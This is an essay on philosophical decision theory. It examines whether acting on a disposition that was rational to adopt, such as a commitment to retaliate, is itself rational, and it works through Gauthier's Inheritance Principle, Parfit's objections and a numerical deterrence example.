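# When Two Dispositions Conflict: Deciding Whether to Act on a Disposition It Was Rational to Adopt

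## How two dispositions can disagree about one act

In decision theory, a disposition is a standing tendency to choose a certain kind of act in a certain kind of circumstance. Some people tend to keep a promise even after it has become a burden, and some countries tend to fight any invader, however strong. Such dispositions affect their holders both through the acts they lead to and through their influence on other people who notice them. Lenders trust a person who repays, and a larger neighbour may leave alone a country that would fight back. Sometimes this influence greatly benefits the holder, while the act, if the holder ever has to perform it, only does harm to the holder.

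Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over what a rational agent should do when the time comes to act on such a disposition. David Gauthier, who wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even to one's own disadvantage, held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that serves the agent best. Derek Parfit disagreed. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he argued that a disposition can be good for us, and rational to bring about in ourselves, but still irrational to act on. The dispute is especially awkward when two dispositions support opposite conclusions about the same act. If the Inheritance Principle is right that rational dispositions always produce rational acts, the act then seems both rational and irrational.

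### A defender and an attacker

A defender, either a person or a country, faces a possible attack. If the attacker stays away, the outcome is worth 100 to the defender. If the attacker strikes and the defender holds back, it is worth 40. If the attacker strikes and the defender strikes back, it is worth 0, because retaliation here recovers nothing and only adds to the defender's losses. These numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly the defender prefers one outcome to another. They need not be selfish, since a defender who cares about civilians on the other side can count their deaths among the losses.

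The defender can have either of two dispositions. The retaliatory disposition is the tendency to strike back after an attack. The restraining disposition is the tendency not to strike back when doing so only adds to one's losses. The attacker would like to strike and suffer nothing in return, so the chance of an attack is 0.1 if it knows that the defender has the retaliatory disposition and 0.6 if it knows that the defender has the restraining one.

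| Disposition the attacker knows of | Chance of attack | Utility without an attack | Utility after an attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Restraining | 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 64 |

The last column gives each disposition's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 for the retaliatory disposition and 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64 for the restraining disposition. The retaliatory disposition is therefore the maximizing disposition of the two, meaning it gives its holder at least as much expected utility as any alternative.

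The result holds even if deterrence is far from perfect. Let *p* be the chance that someone attacks a defender known to be retaliatory. That defender's expected utility is 100 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 64 whenever *p* is below 0.36, so the retaliatory disposition is still slightly better when the chance of attack is one in three.

Now suppose the attacker miscalculates or takes the risk, and attacks anyway. The probabilities no longer matter because the attack has happened, so the defender has only two acts to compare. Striking back yields 0 and holding back yields 40. The disposition to strike back was better by 26 points before the attack, but it now leads to an act that is worse by 40.

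Dean and Parfit disagree about what this reversal means. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, grants that a policy can stop being the best one when the world changes, for instance if people become much worse at reading one another. But if a policy is the best one for a certain situation, and that situation then simply arises, Dean finds it perverse to conclude that the policy has become the wrong one. Parfit grants that a would-be deterrer's prospects may once have depended on her willingness to carry out her threat, but asks why she should remain faithful to it now that they no longer do. Comparing the dispositions from a point before the attack gives 90 and 64, while comparing the acts from a point after it gives 0 and 40. Both comparisons are correct, so the arithmetic cannot settle the disagreement.

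The example is idealized, but philosophers took it from a real predicament. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, but that would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate once its cities were gone. He drew several paradoxes about right and wrong from such cases. The same conflict arises for instrumental rationality, which judges an act only by how well it serves the agent's own ends. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) describes this version with two nuclear-armed nations. The defending nation wants above all to avoid an attack, but would rather not retaliate if one comes.

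Many ordinary threats fall outside this pattern. Lewis (1984) pointed out in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that no puzzle arises if retaliation would serve some genuine end or protect a reputation the defender has staked, or if there is a better way to prevent the attack. Kavka expected few actual cases because bluffing is usually a promising alternative, and Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his own country practised. So the 40 and the 0 already include every later benefit of striking back, and striking back is still worse.

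### What the attacker responds to

The 26-point advantage comes entirely from the attacker's reaction, and an attacker might react to a disposition, an intention or a policy. A disposition is a tendency that its holder need never have decided on; a hot-tempered person can be disposed to hit back without having thought about it. An intention is narrower. Lewis described it as some sort of compound of belief and desire about one's own future actions. A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a certain circumstance arises. A policy is a rule that acts can follow, such as "retaliate after any attack". Dean treats a disposition as a steady tendency to conform one's actions to a policy.

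An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but Kavka observed that intentions can also have what he called autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone performs the intended act. Dispositions have them too, and we can measure them in the example. Suppose the attacker believed the defender would retaliate, but the defender would in fact hold back. The chance of attack would be 0.1, and the defender could expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. An openly restraining defender could expect only 64, so the attacker's belief raises the expected payoff by 30 points. Being truly ready to retaliate then lowers it by 4 points, because it adds a one-in-ten chance of losing 40, and this leaves a net gain of 26.

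MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, uses the term "Paradoxical Choice Situations" for cases in which the basis of an agent's choices, which may be a disposition, intention, belief or preference, affects what other agents choose. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, identifies the cases Gauthier relied on, in which an agent maximizes expected utility by intending an act but not by performing it.

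A defender who could bluff successfully would get the 94 without needing the retaliatory disposition. Participants in the debate therefore assume that agents cannot hide their dispositions. An agent is transparent if others can detect its dispositions with certainty, and translucent if others can detect them better than by chance, but with some mistakes. Translucency is enough for Gauthier's argument. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) focuses on cases in which the agent is a poor deceiver, the other party is a good judge of sincerity, and only a sincere assurance will have the desired effect.

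Whether the conflict arises depends on how translucent the defender is. Suppose the attacker identifies the defender's disposition correctly with probability *q*, mistakes it for the other one the rest of the time, and attacks at the rate that fits its belief. The retaliatory disposition then has an expected utility of 40 + 50*q*, and the restraining disposition has 94 − 30*q*. With perfect detection, these are the earlier values of 90 and 64. With detection no better than a coin toss, they are 65 and 79, so the restraining disposition is better. The two are equal at *q* = 0.675. On these numbers, a slightly translucent defender has no reason to want the retaliatory disposition, and the conflict begins only when the attacker is right more than about two-thirds of the time.

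### Having a disposition, acquiring it and acting on it

Someone who calls the retaliatory disposition rational could mean that it is rational to have it, to acquire it, or to strike back. Even within the example, one of these can be rational when another is not.

Having the disposition is worth 90 to the defender, against 64 without it, provided that the attacker knows the defender has it. Acquiring it is something the defender does or undergoes at a particular time. Parfit mentions drugs and hypnosis as possible methods, each with its disadvantages. If the process took 30 points from the defender, it would not be worth going through for a gain of 26, but a defender who already had the disposition would still be better off with it. Acting on the disposition after an attack yields 0, against 40 for not acting on it.

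Dean gives a different reason for distinguishing the first two. Gauthier measures utility by an agent's current preferences, which need not include a preference for doing well over a whole life. A disposition might therefore bring an agent more utility over a lifetime than any other, even though choosing it would not best satisfy the agent's present preferences. In Dean's terms, such a disposition would be rational but not rationally chosen.

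The gap between having a disposition and acting on it is clearest when the benefit of having it does not depend on any act. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some low minimum. Falling below the minimum would plainly be in one's interests, but it would not make the resulting muddled choices any more sensible. Chappell concludes that whether a disposition is desirable is a separate question from whether it is rational to choose in accordance with it.

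Intentions are harder to divide up because a deliberately formed intention belongs to two acts. Kavka describes it as the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the act it aims at. Someone who assesses the intention as part of its formation will approve of it for its deterrent effect, while someone who assesses it as part of the intended act will condemn it because the retaliation would be useless. The two assessments normally agree, which is perhaps why people rarely distinguish them in everyday speech. Separate assessment is the view that having a disposition, acquiring it and acting on it should each be judged on their own, so that one can be rational and another irrational. Lewis and Parfit hold this view, and Gauthier rejects it.

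### Two kinds of conflict

An agent can have two dispositions that conflict. Nearly everyone has something like the restraining disposition as a general habit. People cut their losses, write off bad debts and walk away from quarrels they cannot win. A defender with this habit might also acquire the retaliatory disposition when threatened. The defender can have both for years without conflict, because the retaliatory disposition responds to an attack and the restraining disposition responds to any occasion on which hitting back would only add to one's losses. An attack that makes retaliation pointless triggers both dispositions, and the defender cannot act on both.

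The conflict creates a practical problem for the defender even before an attack, because the attacker will want to know which disposition would prevail. Suppose that each would prevail half the time, that the attacker knows this, and that the chance of attack falls linearly from 0.6 to 0.1 as the probability of retaliation rises from 0 to 1. The chance of attack is then 0.35, and the defender's expected utility is 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 40 = 72. This is better than open restraint but much worse than the 90 the defender would get with only the retaliatory disposition.

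Conflict can also arise between a disposition that the agent has and one that it would now do better to have. In this case the agent has only the retaliatory disposition, though after the attack it would be 40 points better off with the restraining one. Parfit stresses that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. In one of his examples, two people on a desert island can read each other's characters perfectly. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless the other serves him. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which keeps him free. Then, just as a rescue party lands on the beach, the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man is disposed to refuse, but he would now do far better with the ordinary disposition to hand over a coconut when the alternative is death.

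This kind of conflict can arise before anyone has to act. If spies could no longer read the defender's resolve, and the chance of attack on a retaliatory defender rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the retaliatory disposition would be worth 50. If the restraining disposition were still worth 64, it would be the better one to have, even though nobody had attacked and the defender did not yet have to decide whether to retaliate.

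The difference affects what would count as a solution. An agent with both dispositions needs to know which one to act on, while an agent with only the disastrous one needs to know whether a disposition it lacks bears on what it should do, and perhaps also whether it can still change.

### Whether an agent has only one total disposition

A critic may deny that the first of these predicaments can exist. Leaving chance aside, what the defender does when attacked depends on its total disposition, which is everything about it taken together, including its values, habits, beliefs and standing orders. If the defender strikes back, its total disposition was retaliatory, and if it holds back, its total disposition was restraining all along and the attacker had misread it. On this account, nobody has two dispositions towards a single act or acts against the disposition they have.

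This is correct about total dispositions, but "disposition" ordinarily means something less specific. The standard philosophical account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) surveys, pairs a disposition with a stimulus and a characteristic manifestation. For example, a fragile glass breaks when struck. Many philosophers hold that a glass in protective packing is still fragile, although it would not break if struck, because the packing only "masks" the disposition. In the same way, a defender could have a real disposition to retaliate that a stronger habit of cutting losses would mask when the time came. Other philosophers reply with a more specific description. They say the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing, which is very close to the critic's own move. Either description can fit the glass, and the choice between them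 does not change what the glass will do.

For deterrence, how much the attacker can see matters more. Spies and informants can discover a government's plans, the character of its commanders and its record in earlier crises, but they are unlikely to discover every detail that will settle what happens in a particular hour. Suppose the defender's retaliatory disposition would fail in one case out of twenty, through a last-minute change of heart that no outsider could foresee. The attacker detects only the general tendency, so the chance of attack remains 0.1. The defender's expected utility rises from 90 to 90.2, because the defender is 40 points better off when an attack comes and the disposition fails. At this level of description, it makes sense to say that the defender had the retaliatory disposition, benefited from it, and then did better by acting against it.

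The result changes when the disposition is described completely, because an attacker who could read the defender's total disposition would also see the one-in-twenty failure to retaliate. If the chance of attack again depends linearly on the chance of retaliation, it rises to 0.125, and the defender's expected utility falls to 87.75. Exceptions that brought a small gain when nobody could detect them now bring a loss. The defender also cannot keep the benefit by writing a sensible exception into the disposition from the start, such as "retaliate, unless retaliation would only add to my losses". Every attack in the example falls under that exception, so the defender would in effect have the restraining disposition, with its expected utility of 64.

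The defender cannot plan the unforeseen change of heart either. A defender who planned to retreat at the last moment would not have intended to retaliate, and a good enough observer would notice. Similarly, Gauthier argues that a person can sincerely promise help and later fail to give it, but cannot choose the two together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it.

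So if "disposition" always means an agent's total disposition, the critic's argument does remove conflict between two dispositions that one agent holds. It does not remove conflict between the total disposition an agent has and another the agent could have had. A defender whose total disposition is retaliatory gets 0 after an attack, but would have got 40 after the same attack with a total disposition to hold back. Describing the two dispositions more precisely does not remove that conflict.

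The critic might go further and argue that, since a defender with a retaliatory total disposition cannot hold back, it makes no sense to say that it ought to. Parfit answers a closely related argument about people who find their dispositions too strong to overcome. He holds that, in the sense of "could" that matters for judging an act, a person could have acted otherwise if nothing but their own desires or dispositions stood in the way. The strength of a disposition may excuse someone from certain kinds of criticism, but it does not make the act rational. If it did, he adds, and if determinism were true, every act anyone ever performed would be rational.

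## The Inheritance Principle and the contradiction it produces

The standard theory of rational choice ranks the available acts by expected utility, and at each decision the agent chooses an act that has the most. Only future consequences count, so having made a threat or a promise is never in itself a reason to carry it out. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, point out that an agent who reasons like this cannot threaten convincingly. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out usually brings no further benefit and leaves the agent worse off, and the person threatened can see this. Promises have the same weakness whenever the agent would gain by breaking them.

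Gauthier kept the idea that rationality consists in maximizing expected utility, but he applied this standard to dispositions and judged acts only by the dispositions they express.

### Maximizing with dispositions

Gauthier first applied this idea to deterrence in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). If forming the intention to retaliate gives a defender more expected utility than not forming it, forming it is rational. From this he inferred that it would also be rational to act on the intention if deterrence failed. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) reasoned similarly about whether threats are morally permissible. He describes the shared position as the view that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

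The inference can also go from the act to the intention. In *Devil's Bargains*, Lewis compares Gauthier's answer with that of Anthony Kenny, who argued that because retaliating is wrong, intending to retaliate is wrong too. Kenny was concerned with morality and Gauthier with rationality, but both assumed, unlike Lewis and Kavka, that the intention and the act must receive the same verdict.

Gauthier defended the assumption in a reply to Lewis. He argued that to call an act irrational is to claim that nobody should perform it. Someone who accepts a deterrent policy accepts the acts it requires, and so cannot consistently claim that nobody should perform them. Parfit objects that the policy requires only the intention to retaliate, and that the retaliation itself is an unwelcome side effect.

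Gauthier also thought that a defender who believed retaliation was irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. This would explain why a rational defender needs the link between intention and act, but at most it would show that the defender would be better off believing in the link, not that the link exists.

*Morals by Agreement* (1986) extends the argument from intentions to dispositions, and from threats to agreements. It centres on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, illustrates the dilemma with two armed people in a lawless state of nature, who can each give up the use of force or keep it. Suppose exploiting a disarmed neighbour is worth 100, peace 70, war 30, and being exploited 0. Keeping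 one's weapons is then worth 30 more than giving them up, whatever the other person does. If both follow the standard theory, each gets 30 when they could have had 70. An agreement to disarm does not help, because each would still gain 30 by breaking it.

Gauthier calls someone who follows the standard theory a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer, by contrast, is willing to join a cooperative arrangement if she would do no worse when everyone joins than when everyone acts individually, and if she would get roughly what a rational bargain would give her. She then cooperates only if she expects more from doing so, given how likely the others are to cooperate, than she would get if nobody did. In the example, if the other person will disarm with probability *p*, disarming has an expected utility of 70*p*. Universal non-cooperation is worth 30, so she disarms when *p* is above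 3/7, or about 43%. A straightforward maximizer never disarms, because keeping the weapons is always worth 30 points more.

If people can read one another's dispositions, two constrained maximizers make an agreement and get 70 each, while a straightforward maximizer finds no partner and gets 30. Constrained maximization is therefore the better disposition to have, even though someone who has it gets 30 points less by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

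Constrained maximization does not by itself support retaliation. Darwall (1986) explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* that a constrained maximizer maximizes her own utility outside mutually beneficial agreements. A defender has no such agreement with its attacker, so a constrained maximizer would hold back. The argument for retaliation depends on Gauthier's more general claim about dispositions. In *Morals by Agreement*, he counts a disposition as rational if and only if its holder can expect at least as much utility from the choices it produces as from those any alternative disposition would produce. A particular choice is then rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition. For a transparent defender in the running example, the retaliatory disposition passes this test, so retaliation would be rational. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier departs from parts of this view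 and no longer treats threats and assurances alike.

### The principle and its relatives

Gauthier thought it obvious that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, her choices are rational too. Darwall named this the Inheritance Principle, because the acts inherit their rationality from the dispositions. In his more explicit version, if a fully rational agent's disposition to follow some principle of conduct is rational, acts that accord with that principle are also rational.

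This version applies only to fully rational agents and only to dispositions to follow a principle. Darwall adds that the agent must choose the acts because she believes they have the features that the principle picks out, so behaviour that happens to fit the principle for some other reason does not count.

The restrictions matter because Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, attacked two simpler principles that resemble this one, which he called G1 and G2. According to G1, if it would be rational for someone to give himself a motive, and irrational to make himself lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. In Parfit's counterexample, Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but the crazy things he does afterward are still irrational.

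Darwall points out that Gauthier could agree, because the drugged man is not following any recognizable principle of conduct and so the Inheritance Principle does not apply to him. Gauthier did not use this restriction, however. According to Parfit, he later claimed that the drugged man's acts were rational because they came from the best disposition to have at the time.

According to G2, if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that a certain way of acting is rational, then it is rational for him to act in that way. Parfit tests this principle with a version of the coconut case in which the islander could come to ignore threats only by making himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. It was rational for him to adopt this belief, but it is still irrational to act on it when the bomber makes the fatal threat.

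In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier himself rejects G2 for people who reason imperfectly. His example is a wishful thinker who confuses what she hopes for with what she can expect. If she usually overestimates her chances by 20 percentage points, she would do well to follow a rule of subtracting 20 points from every estimate. But when her estimate happens to be accurate, the subtraction makes it wrong, and the rule's general usefulness does not make the resulting act rational. Darwall explains that the rule is worth following only because it brings her acts closer to those an accurate reasoner would choose.

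The Inheritance Principle survives some of the cases that refute G1 and G2, but the same defense does not work for retaliation. "Retaliate after any attack" is a recognizable principle, and a defender can adopt it without wishful thinking or any other defect of reasoning. Darwall therefore treats Parfit's example of a disastrous threat as an objection to both the Inheritance Principle and G2. In 1986, Gauthier simply denied that it was a counterexample. His answer is consistent, but it gives someone who finds carrying out the threat plainly irrational no independent reason to accept the principle.

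### Consistency and derivation

Darwall, who credits the point to David Velleman, notes that one could accept the Inheritance Principle merely as a consistency requirement. It would then rule out any theory on which a fully rational agent's dispositions are rational but the choices that express them are irrational. But it would not determine whether to revise the judgement about the disposition or the judgement about the choice when they conflict. Someone who is certain that pointless retaliation is irrational could conclude that a fully rational defender would not have the retaliatory disposition, however well it deters attacks.

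Gauthier needs the stronger claim that the choice is rational *because* the disposition is. On this reading, we first determine which dispositions a fully rational person would have, then use them to decide which acts are rational. So we cannot reject the retaliatory disposition by arguing that retaliation is irrational, because whether the act is rational depends entirely on the disposition it expresses.

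Parfit can accept the consistency requirement if "rational disposition" means something different. On the standard theory, the supremely rational disposition is, in one sense, the disposition to do whatever the theory counts as rational. This disposition and the acts it produces are both rational. But the disposition is rational in this sense only because the acts are, whereas Gauthier needs the acts to be rational because the disposition is. It may also be a bad disposition to have. In the deterrence example, a defender known to maximize with every act would not retaliate after an attack, and would have an expected utility of 64 instead of 90.

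Darwall thinks the principle can provide an independent argument about acts only if we can describe a rational person without first deciding which acts are rational, and without relying on a standard that could judge acts directly. If the same standard can judge both the person and the acts, the two judgements may diverge, as they do when we use expected utility to compare the defender's dispositions before an attack and its acts afterwards.

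According to Morris and Ripstein, Michael Thompson finds a similar structure in other areas of ethics. A rule-utilitarian justifies an act by showing that it belongs to a justified practice. Many people also think that having made a promise excludes some considerations that would otherwise justify breaking it. In each case, a justified general practice or disposition justifies a particular act, even though the considerations that support the practice may count against the act.

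### The contradiction, premise by premise

Suppose the defender has been attacked and must now strike back or hold back. The contradiction follows from six premises:

1. The defender is fully rational, and both the retaliatory and the restraining disposition are dispositions to follow a principle of conduct that it could adopt.
2. A disposition is rational if and only if it gives its holder at least as much expected utility as any alternative.
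3. Before the attack, the retaliatory disposition meets this test and the restraining disposition does not, because their expected utilities are 90 and 64.
4. After the attack, the restraining disposition meets the test and the retaliatory disposition does not, because they now yield 40 and 0.
5. Both comparisons count when we judge the act.
6. An act is rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition.

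Striking back expresses the retaliatory disposition. That disposition is rational by the comparison made before the attack, so striking back is rational. By the comparison made after the attack, the disposition is not rational, so striking back is irrational. Holding back is likewise irrational by the earlier comparison and rational by the later one. Since the defender can only strike back or hold back, it must retaliate according to the earlier comparison and must not according to the later one.

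The sixth premise is stronger than the Inheritance Principle as Darwall states it. He says only that an act is rational *if* it expresses a rational disposition. With that weaker premise, striking back and holding back would both be rational. This is a contradiction only if at most one of them can be rational, and sometimes either of two alternatives is rational, as when a traveller chooses between two equally good routes. To conclude that one of the defender's acts is irrational, we also need the claim that an act is rational *only if* it expresses a rational disposition. Gauthier accepts this claim, and Darwall includes it when he sets out Gauthier's theory in full.

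Gauthier could avoid the contradiction by giving up the "only if" claim and allowing the defender to do either. But he wanted to show that a rational person will keep an agreement even when she would gain by breaking it. If the principle merely permits her to keep it, breaking it could be just as rational, and her partners would lack the assurance they need.

The problem remains even if an agent cannot have two conflicting total dispositions, because the premises only require a comparison between the disposition the defender has and one it could have had.

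Parfit tries to produce a similar conflict using only Gauthier's theory. He imagines what he calls a meta-disposition, a disposition to lose one's other dispositions whenever they become disastrous. He claims that having this meta-disposition would be in one's interests and that, by Gauthier's theory, acting on it would therefore be rational. A disposition to ignore threats, or to carry them out, would then conflict with the meta-disposition to lose it.

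This works less well before an attack if the defender is transparent. The attacker could see that the defender would abandon the retaliatory disposition as soon as it became disastrous, so the chance of attack would be 0.6 again. The defender's expected utility would be 64, so the meta-disposition would not be the best one to have. After the attack, it would be worth having because it would save 40 points. Parfit's argument therefore succeeds in the deterrence case only if we may assess the meta-disposition after the attack, which Gauthier could dispute.

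Each of the proposed solutions gives up at least one premise:

| Proposal | What its supporters reject |
|---|---|
| Judge acts and dispositions separately | That an act is rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition |
| Rank dispositions by time | That the comparisons made before and after the attack have equal authority |
| Choose the disposition from a point before the case begins | That a comparison made after the attack can change the verdict |
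| Rank dispositions by content | That giving the most expected utility is enough to make any disposition rational, whether it concerns threats or assurances |
| Revise preferences | That the defender still prefers holding back once the attack has happened |
| Sophisticated choice | That a fully rational defender can adopt a plan to retaliate when it predicts that it will not want to carry it out |
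| Resolute choice | That a defender who has adopted the best plan should compare its options afresh after the attack |

Darwall objects to Gauthier that a person could come to prefer keeping her agreements, strongly enough for others to trust her. Since Gauthier measures utility by present preferences, keeping an agreement would then maximize her utility, and she would not need a new theory of rational action. Darwall notes that this objection is not available if rationality requires a person to make her whole life go as well as possible, since a preference for keeping agreements might not make her life go better.

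### Kagan's dilemma

Even if the six premises were consistent, Gauthier would still need a reason for assessing dispositions first and acts only through them. In some passages of *Morals by Agreement*, he asks whether a rational individual would choose straightforward or constrained maximization as a disposition, and concludes that the individual would choose constrained maximization. But the individual uses the standard theory to make this choice, and Gauthier then wants to replace that theory.

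Shelly Kagan objected to this form of argument in a letter to Parfit, who used the objection in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose the standard theory implies that the defender should make itself believe that retaliation is rational, because this belief would help to prevent an attack. If the theory is true, the belief must be false, because the theory counts pointless retaliation as irrational. If the theory is false, its support for adopting the belief gives us no reason to think the belief true. So the argument doesn't support the belief in either case.

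Some people reply that even a false theory might lend a belief some support by implying that we should adopt it. Parfit answers that a false theory of rationality might also imply that we should make ourselves believe that the Earth is flat, and this would be no evidence that it is. He adds that the dilemma does not depend on whether theories of rationality can be true, because we can restate it by asking which theory is best justified.

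Kagan's dilemma does not show that retaliation is irrational, since some other argument might support it. We might also be better off not believing the standard theory, but this is not an objection to it. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it tells everyone to believe some other theory, and he argues that such a theory could still be the best one.

Darwall finds an alternative interpretation of Gauthier that avoids the dilemma. On this interpretation, Gauthier begins with the claim that rational people's dispositions yield at least as much utility as any alternatives, then uses the Inheritance Principle to reach a conclusion about their acts. Gauthier himself describes the choice between dispositions as only a "heuristic device" for expressing this starting point. Nobody uses the standard theory of rational acts to choose a new one, so the argument does not have as a premise a theory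 that it later rejects.

This interpretation removes the circularity but leaves the starting point unsupported. Parfit considers whether Gauthier could defend the starting point by arguing that we would be better off if we accepted his theory, and replies that this would confuse two kinds of reason. Evidence that a belief is true gives us an epistemic reason to hold it, while the benefits of holding it give us only a practical reason to acquire it. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and accepted that those beliefs would still be false.

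Gauthier has a better defence if he appeals to the benefits of following his theory, not just of believing it. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, attributes to him this kind of test, on which the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. But Parfit points out that a follower of the standard theory would also try to acquire the most beneficial dispositions. In the deterrence example, both theories favour acquiring the retaliatory disposition, with its expected utility of 90. They differ only on whether acting on it would be rational. Gauthier's theory therefore does better on this test only if followers of the standard theory would find the disposition harder or more burdensome to acquire. That might be true of some agents, particularly those who cannot intend an act they consider irrational,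 but not of every possible agent.

### Darwall's charge of instability

Darwall compares this dispute with an older one in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their consequences are. Their critics observe that people who always try to produce the best consequences may do worse than others, for instance because they cannot form real friendships. Consequentialists usually reply that a theory of right action need not require us to be motivated by it, so it can be right to become the sort of person who will sometimes act wrongly. Parfit defends the standard theory of rationality in the same way, by using one aim to judge dispositions and acts separately.

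Other moral philosophers begin with an account of the good person and derive an account of right action from it. Aristotle described a person with particular virtues, and Kant described one who governs herself by principles. Gauthier appears to approach rationality similarly. He even endorses a Kantian idea of full rationality, in which a person can examine and change her own standard of choice.

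But Gauthier's account of the rational person rests on the more basic aim of maximizing utility. Darwall argues that this makes the theory unstable. If utility determines which dispositions are rational, it is unclear why it should not also determine which acts are rational. And if an act can be rational without serving the agent's utility, it is unclear why a rational person must have the dispositions that serve it best. The first thought leads back to the standard theory, and the second leads to an account of rational people that does not depend on utility.

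Gauthier might reply that assessing dispositions measures utility more completely, because a disposition's value includes both the effects of the acts it produces and its effects on other people. On this view, judging the act alone leaves out the deterrent benefit.

This is a good reason to use the more complete measure when deciding which disposition to have, but not clearly a reason to use it when deciding how to act after an attack. By then, in the example, striking back cannot add to deterrence. Someone who cares only about utility could accept that the retaliatory disposition was worth 90 and still see no reason to give up 40 points by acting on it.

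Gauthier also cannot avoid the difficulty by defining a "rational" act as one that a fully rational person's principles would require. Darwall observes that we could then ask whether we should perform an act that is rational in this sense. If our fundamental aim is to maximize utility, the natural answer is that we should only if it serves that aim. Rule-consequentialists face the same difficulty if they define right acts as those that follow the most beneficial rules, since we can still ask why we should follow the rules when breaking them would have better consequences.

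Darwall proposes removing utility from the foundation and making the account of the rational person fully Kantian. On his account, a rational person governs herself by principles and can critically assess even the most basic of them. An act is rational if and only if it accords with principles that such people could accept. We identify these principles by asking which ones would be worth choosing, from a standpoint impartial between all rational people, to guide everyone's conduct.

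Darwall models this standpoint on John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. In Darwall's version, they know even less about themselves. They need some interests to guide their choice, but they have only the interests that people have as rational agents. Serving these interests is not an external goal that makes someone rational. Darwall admits that his sketch is too brief to be convincing on its own.

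He does not apply the proposal to deterrence, but it would change how we assess the defender's dispositions. The figures of 90 and 64 before the attack, and of 40 and 0 after it, measure only the defender's preferences, so they would not determine which principle to choose from a standpoint impartial between the defender, the attacker and everyone else. If the proposal is right, the premise that a disposition is rational if and only if it maximizes its holder's expected utility is false, so the two comparisons no longer give contradictory verdicts on retaliation. This leaves open whether people at the impartial standpoint would choose a principle of retaliation.

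The proposal also changes what it means to ask whether retaliation is rational. For Darwall's Kantian, morality and practical rationality impose the same requirements, except in the limited sense in which it is rational to take the means to whatever ends one happens to have. The defender was using "rational" in that limited sense when it asked what would best serve its own preferences, and the Kantian theory does not answer that question.

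## Judging acts and dispositions separately

The contradiction depends on the premise that an act is rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition. Without that premise, the two comparisons can differ without contradiction, because the earlier one concerns which disposition the defender should want to have before an attack and the later one concerns what it should do after an attack. David Lewis, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit all deal with the conflict this way. To be convincing, they have to explain why such a natural premise is false, and how someone who considers retaliation irrational could be disposed to retaliate at all.

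### Parfit's two cases

Schelling's Case is named after Thomas Schelling, a theorist of conflict who pointed out that being irrational can help a person deter others. In Parfit's full version, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber might kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now useless, and he has less reason to kill anyone because a man in this state cannot call the police. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

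Gauthier objected that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is beyond the reach of threats, so any theory would count them as rational. Parfit then changes the case. The robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the acts do nothing to convince him. Burning the manuscripts now has only bad effects, but it comes from a disposition that is protecting the family, so Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational. Parfit finds this implication extreme, since even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and the drugged man is trying to defeat his own.

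Gauthier also replied that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate, so it does not matter if the verdict sounds odd. Parfit answered that he was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. Gauthier had claimed that the case shows that our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken, and he could not show this by giving the word a new meaning.

Your Fatal Threat is the desert-island case of the bomb and the coconut. In the first version, the islander becomes someone who ignores threats because he reasonably expects this to be best for him, as his only way to avoid being the bomber's slave. The bomber then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit later added a rescue party and other details as Gauthier changed his view about when a disposition has to be beneficial.

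At the time, Gauthier held that if we acquire a disposition because we reasonably believe it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. The islander meets this condition, so it would be rational for him to refuse the coconut and die. Parfit thinks this is plainly false.

Gauthier explained why the islander might not have acquired a subtler disposition, to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. The islander could reasonably have believed that any exception would make the disposition less valuable in advance. A bomber who could see the exception would presumably make only threats that would be disastrous to ignore. Parfit adds that Gauthier should not want to allow such exceptions anyway, because a trustworthy person could then claim a similar one when keeping a promise became too burdensome.

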